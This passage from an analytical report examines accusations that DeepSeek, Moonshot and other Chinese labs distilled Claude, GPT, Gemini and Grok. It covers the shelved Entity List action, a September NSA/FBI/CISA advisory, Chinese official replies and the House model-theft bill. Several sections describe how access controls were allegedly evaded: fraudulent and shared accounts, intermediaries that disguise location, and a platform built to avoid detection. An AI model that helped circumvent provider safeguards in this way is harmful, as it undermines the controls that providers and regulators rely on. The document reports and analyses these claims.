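But a cold start can be more important than its size suggests. If a model fails every attempt at a certain kind of problem, reinforcement learning has no success to build on. A few thousand good examples can enable some attempts to succeed. DeepSeek's small number of exchanges with Claude could have mattered to V4 in this way, if it used them for the cold start. However, the examples don't have to come from an American model. The Zyphra essay points out that China has plenty of experts who could write them, and suggests that its laboratories prefer to distil because that is much cheaper and nearly as good.

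Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, also expects Chinese companies would manage without American models. He thinks an end to distillation would be a temporary setback for companies that rely on it, and would hurt independent laboratories more than the big technology companies, which have their own sources of data. When V4 came out, DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund and had no large consumer business apart from its chatbot, so it seems to be among the more exposed laboratories.

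These writers do not deny that Chinese laboratories have broken the rules. In *The distillation panic*, which Interconnects published on May 4, Lambert called it important to stop them from getting around the limits on American services. He preferred "jailbreaking or abuse" to "distillation attacks" because he sees the companies' way of getting access as the unusual part, and training on another model's answers as normal practice. The Olmo models he helped build were trained on answers from both open and closed models, and he thinks most start-ups and research groups smaller than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent.

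If Lambert is right, the offence lies in the queries, and proof that DeepSeek trained V4 on the answers would add little to it. He worried that lawmakers would miss this distinction and make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models in the United States. American academics and small companies depend on those models, and he estimated that replacing them would take more than six months.

The sceptics have a stake in distillation. A Zyphra employee says the company distils other companies' models, and Lambert's work relies on the same practice. Distillation by American developers supports the charge of double standards, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek didn't do the same.

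### The Chinese reading

Chinese officials answered the accusation with general denials. Fudan University published the fullest Chinese argument on May 20, in an article that presents distillation as a pretext for tighter technology controls. According to the article, the leading American companies worry about the return on their huge investments, and the government uses a vague definition of distillation to portray a technical practice as a security threat.

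The Fudan article supports this by noting that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the model-theft bill the day before the memo, together with two bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The votes do show that distillation had become part of a wider campaign to restrict China's access to technology. But an accusation can be politically convenient and still be true, and officials who sincerely believed the companies would probably have acted the same way.

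The article also calls the American companies hypocritical. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. After Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories in February, Elon Musk mocked it for complaining that others had stolen what it had stolen from human programmers.

The comparison has some force, but it also slightly helps Anthropic's case. The court in the authors' lawsuit treated training on lawfully acquired books as possible fair use but let the claims over pirated copies go ahead. It distinguished how a company gets its material from how it uses that material, much as Lambert does with distillation.

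The Fudan article argues, like Lambert, that top models increasingly depend on reinforcement learning for their ability, V4 included. It also argues that Chinese developers have done much original work on architecture, which distillation cannot transfer. The second argument is right about DeepSeek's attention designs, although the article's list of Chinese innovations also includes mixture of experts, which is older than DeepSeek. Original architecture also doesn't show what text V4 learned from.

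The article also concedes that American measures against distillation will cause, in the short term, "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data" and a sudden rise in the cost of the late stages of training. The measures could have that effect only if Chinese developers were using American models' outputs in those stages. The article does not name the developers, so this is not definite evidence about DeepSeek, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Washington invented the problem.

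## The shelved blacklisting and the September advisory naming DeepSeek

Kratsios's memo and the State Department's cable carried no penalties, and Brandt was among those who wanted the government to put the companies involved on the Entity List. A government committee had already approved listing DeepSeek in 2025, but by June 2026 the Commerce Department still had not published the listing. In September, three security agencies accused DeepSeek of distillation in much more detail than the memo or the cable. Their accusation concerns its older models, R1 and V3.

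### The Entity List decision

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and BIS is likely to refuse one. Officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes Treasury decide together whom to list, and BIS publishes the names.

Reuters reported on June 16, in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, that the committee had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other companies in 2025, according to two people familiar with the matter. The blacklistings of more than 100 companies were awaiting publication. Some of these companies had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones, and officials had marked dozens of others as risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

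According to the same sources, the Trump administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. Reuters did not report a direct order from the White House. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay and said only that it uses "many policy and enforcement tools".

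The freeze applied to all companies, so it was not a judgment on DeepSeek's case. CSIS calculates in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none from October 2025 to at least June 26, 2026. The pause began around the time of the October truce with China, half a year before V4 came out. The companies' complaints in February and the memo in April evidently did not persuade Commerce to make an exception.

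Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the White House also discussed an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. That year, the National Security Agency (NSA) considered a public warning about Chinese AI laboratories.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, responded to the Reuters story by criticising the Entity List in general and urging Washington to stop politicising trade and technology. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted an expert who called the delay, if true, "a positive signal" for US-China relations.

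A listing would have had a limited effect on DeepSeek, because export controls already kept Nvidia's best chips from being sold to China. The company's main loss would have been the less advanced hardware, software and technical help that it could still legally get from American suppliers. Americans could have gone on downloading V4, since the list restricts what they send to a company, not what they receive from it. A listing would also have done little to stop distillation, since Anthropic already refuses customers in China and its complaint is about people who disguised where they were.

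### The grounds for listing DeepSeek

Reuters did not report the committee's formal reasons. It repeated a senior State Department official's 2025 claim that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. The distillation complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the story covers next, can't have been a reason for the vote because they date from February 2026 and the committee voted in 2025. Its members could have considered the earlier suspicions about R1, though nobody has reported that they did.

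There is some public evidence of military use. CNAS (2026) writes that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. Since anyone can download DeepSeek's models, this doesn't show that the company helped. The State Department official's claim of active support is more serious, but the June story gives no evidence for it. Evidence of military ties or shell companies wouldn't show what text DeepSeek used to train V4.

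The freeze did not cover every government list. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. It generally may not sign contracts with companies on that list. Cleary Trade Watch does not mention DeepSeek among the notable additions.

### The July accusation against Moonshot AI

On July 16, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale and avoid detection, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

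In this statement, Kratsios named the company, the model it had allegedly copied and the resulting product. He had made no such statement about V4. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that he did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not reply to Johnson's request for comment before publication.

According to Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, researchers doubted the charge because Anthropic had opened Claude Fable 5 to the public only on July 1. That left 15 days, far too few to pre-train a model of K3's size. Moonshot might still have had time for a last round of fine-tuning on some of Fable's answers. If Kratsios is right, Fable probably improved a nearly finished model and cannot account for most of what K3 can do.

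Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios and called adversarial distillation industrial espionage. According to Axios, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of penalties the day before Kratsios's post. He said of foreign models that steal from American companies that "we have the ability to sanction them" (Bloomberg, cited in Quartz (2026)). On July 27, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the charge lacked "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also made the timing argument, citing the very short interval between American and Chinese model releases. The statement's translators at Georgetown University noted that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese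 companies while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

In April, officials may have avoided naming products because of the coming summit in Beijing. By July the summit was over, and they were willing to name a Chinese model within a week of its release. They could have added V4 to the charge then or in September, but did not.

### The advisory of September 8

On September 8, the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). WaterISAC (2026), which passes security warnings on to water utilities, lists it as AA26-251A. Advisories of this kind give companies information and advice but do not impose penalties.

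The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the companies used intermediaries and shared accounts that hid who was asking. They also say the Chinese government was likely aware of this, which Kratsios had not claimed in his memo, although being aware of a campaign is much less than ordering one. In American intelligence reports, "likely" usually means a probability of 55% to 80%, but the agencies may not have used the word in that sense here.

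Most of the company passages give a period and the product that supposedly benefited:

| Company | Period of distillation | American models | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
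| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Step 4 |

The agencies also say that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. DeepSeek's period is the earliest in the table and the only one that ends before late 2025, when work on V4 was presumably well under way.

V4 does not appear in the passage on DeepSeek. The agencies write that DeepSeek "has been conducting" its campaign since late 2024, which suggests that the campaign was still going on, and that it produced training data for DeepSeek's models "including" R1. That wording could include V4. But the agencies named K3, a model less than two months old, and they had more than four months to look into V4. Either they had no comparable information about V4 or they chose not to publish it.

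### The alleged teachers of R1 and V3

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models." DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. Most of the American models are newer than both.

| Model in the agencies' list | Release by its maker |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
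| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | unclear |

The last two names do not exactly match any models OpenAI has released. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

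At least eight of the 12 models therefore cannot have helped to train the original R1 or V3. But DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, and V3.2 in December, so the agencies may be using "R1 and V3" to mean the whole series. That would explain most of the list but not the period, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late to reasonably count as mid-2025.

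The list also lacks o1, the OpenAI model that most people suspected was used to train R1 to reason. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly predate R1, and unlike o1, neither writes out long reasoning before it answers. The list may be incomplete, but it gives little support to the charge that first made DeepSeek notorious.

The later names, if correct, matter more for V4, because they would mean DeepSeek was collecting answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second half of 2025, only months before it released V4. DeepSeek trained V4's base model from scratch, so nothing would have carried over automatically from V3. Engineers could easily have reused the collected text to fine-tune V4's specialists, but the agencies do not say that they did.

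### The capabilities, the volume and the cost

The list of capabilities has nine entries, including legal tasks, following the rules of an API, work as an agent, answering questions, coaching, creative and workplace writing, and writing from drafted reasoning. Mathematics is not on the list, although the agencies include it for Moonshot. Programming is also missing, unless that is what the unclear entry "functional creation optimization" means. V4 did best on public tests in mathematics and programming, so the alleged copying does not closely match its strengths.

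It fits V3's writing slightly better. In the test by Ko and colleagues, V3.2's prose was spread fairly evenly over the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. A mixture of teachers from all three companies might produce that spread, but so could a model with no particular teacher.

The agencies give no separate figure for DeepSeek, only a total of billions of tokens and millions of exchanges across all six companies. That total is vague enough to fit what Anthropic had already published. Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges in February, and Johnson says Anthropic later accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, through 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The only public figure for DeepSeek alone is still Anthropic's 150,000 exchanges.

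The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure comes from the V3 paper, where DeepSeek states that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The agencies are right that $5.6 million is not the full cost of developing V3, but readers who thought it was had overlooked DeepSeek's explanation.

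### How much the agencies show

The agencies don't show how they know what they assert about DeepSeek. The passage contains no account records, sample requests or dated incidents. Chen and Li (2026) make the same complaint about the whole advisory in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times. The charge could still be true, because the NSA and the FBI can obtain communications and company records that they can't publish, and they would risk a good deal of credibility by inventing a list of models.

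The list is also too detailed to come only from Anthropic's February post, since it covers four American companies. Some of the capability labels are in odd English, and the agencies may have translated them from Chinese documents. If so, they may have seen DeepSeek's own plans or records, which would be better evidence than traffic on American servers. This is a guess, and the agencies neither confirm nor rule it out.

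Other details suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully. Moonshot's list names the same Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, "Nano Banana". It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have run that model on its own machines and trained on the results without deceiving anyone. Including it in a list of "malicious" distillation makes it harder to trust that every entry for DeepSeek involved a breach of terms.

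The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development and not a supplement to it. The agencies say the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate this, but the number of exchanges can't show how much a model gained from them. To show that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's work, the agencies would have to compare it with the rest of that work, including pre-training, reinforcement learning and the attention design the company has published in detail, but they make no such comparison.

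Their advice to American companies is more practical. They recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information with other providers, and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. The first two follow the promises in Kratsios's memo. The third could give worse answers to a researcher or company with a heavy but innocent workload, without their knowing it.

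### The replies from China

None of the six companies, including DeepSeek, responded to requests for comment, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

China's commerce ministry answered on September 9. Its spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry offered to discuss AI with Washington and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation.

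The longer Chinese text of the reply includes a complaint that the English report leaves out. The spokesperson said that some American AI companies abuse their strong position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements, and that the advisory seemed to endorse those terms. The complaint doesn't admit that Chinese companies broke these rules, as alleged, but it would be a strange one to make if those companies had no interest in access to American models.

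The ministry also pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models and say so in their research reports. Nvidia does, for example, but DeepSeek's licence permits distillation, while Anthropic's terms do not. The ministry has a stronger case when it objects to security agencies defending the commercial terms of a few companies, because the agencies are treating a breach of contract as a threat to the nation.

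### The House bill on model theft

Congress has considered giving those terms more force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, is the bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on April 15 with John Moolenaar. It defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. One of these must also be true of the queries:

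- they get around access controls or regional restrictions;
- they come from fraudulent or unauthorised accounts;
- they violate terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances, such as the volume of queries, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. They would not have to prove that any answer ended up in a finished product. Under this definition, the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek could count as an attack even if V4 had gained nothing from them.

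As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine who had carried out such attacks. The department would publish a list of those responsible for attacks in the past year, and Commerce would set up a confidential channel for American companies to report attacks. The president could freeze the assets of the companies that officials identified.

The bill would also require the committee behind the Entity List to vote on listing attackers, but only those whose attacks came after the first assessment, so DeepSeek's alleged campaign of 2024 and 2025 would not be enough to force a vote. A vote may not achieve much anyway, since the committee had already approved listing DeepSeek once and Commerce did not publish the result. The bill's original text does not require Commerce to publish.

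The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it unanimously on April 22. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the amended version in firmer language, stating that foreign entities that illicitly access American models "would be subject to export controls and sanctions". It estimates the cost at $35 million through 2031 and projects that the penalties would affect very few additional people and entities.

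The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in principle but finds its definition too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. AI companies write those terms and can change them, so they would partly decide which foreign companies the government can punish. The bill's original text could also reach well beyond China. It counts any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern", which could include a French start-up that trained a small model on Claude's answers. An American company that did the same would not count as one.

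H.R. 8283 had not become law by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Washington to pass it and to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. There is no sign that either had happened by early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it and the president signs it. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder measure that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

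A lawsuit might reveal more than any of these measures, because a court could require both sides to produce their records. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly taken their complaints about DeepSeek to the public, Congress and the White House, which lets them describe their logs without handing them over.
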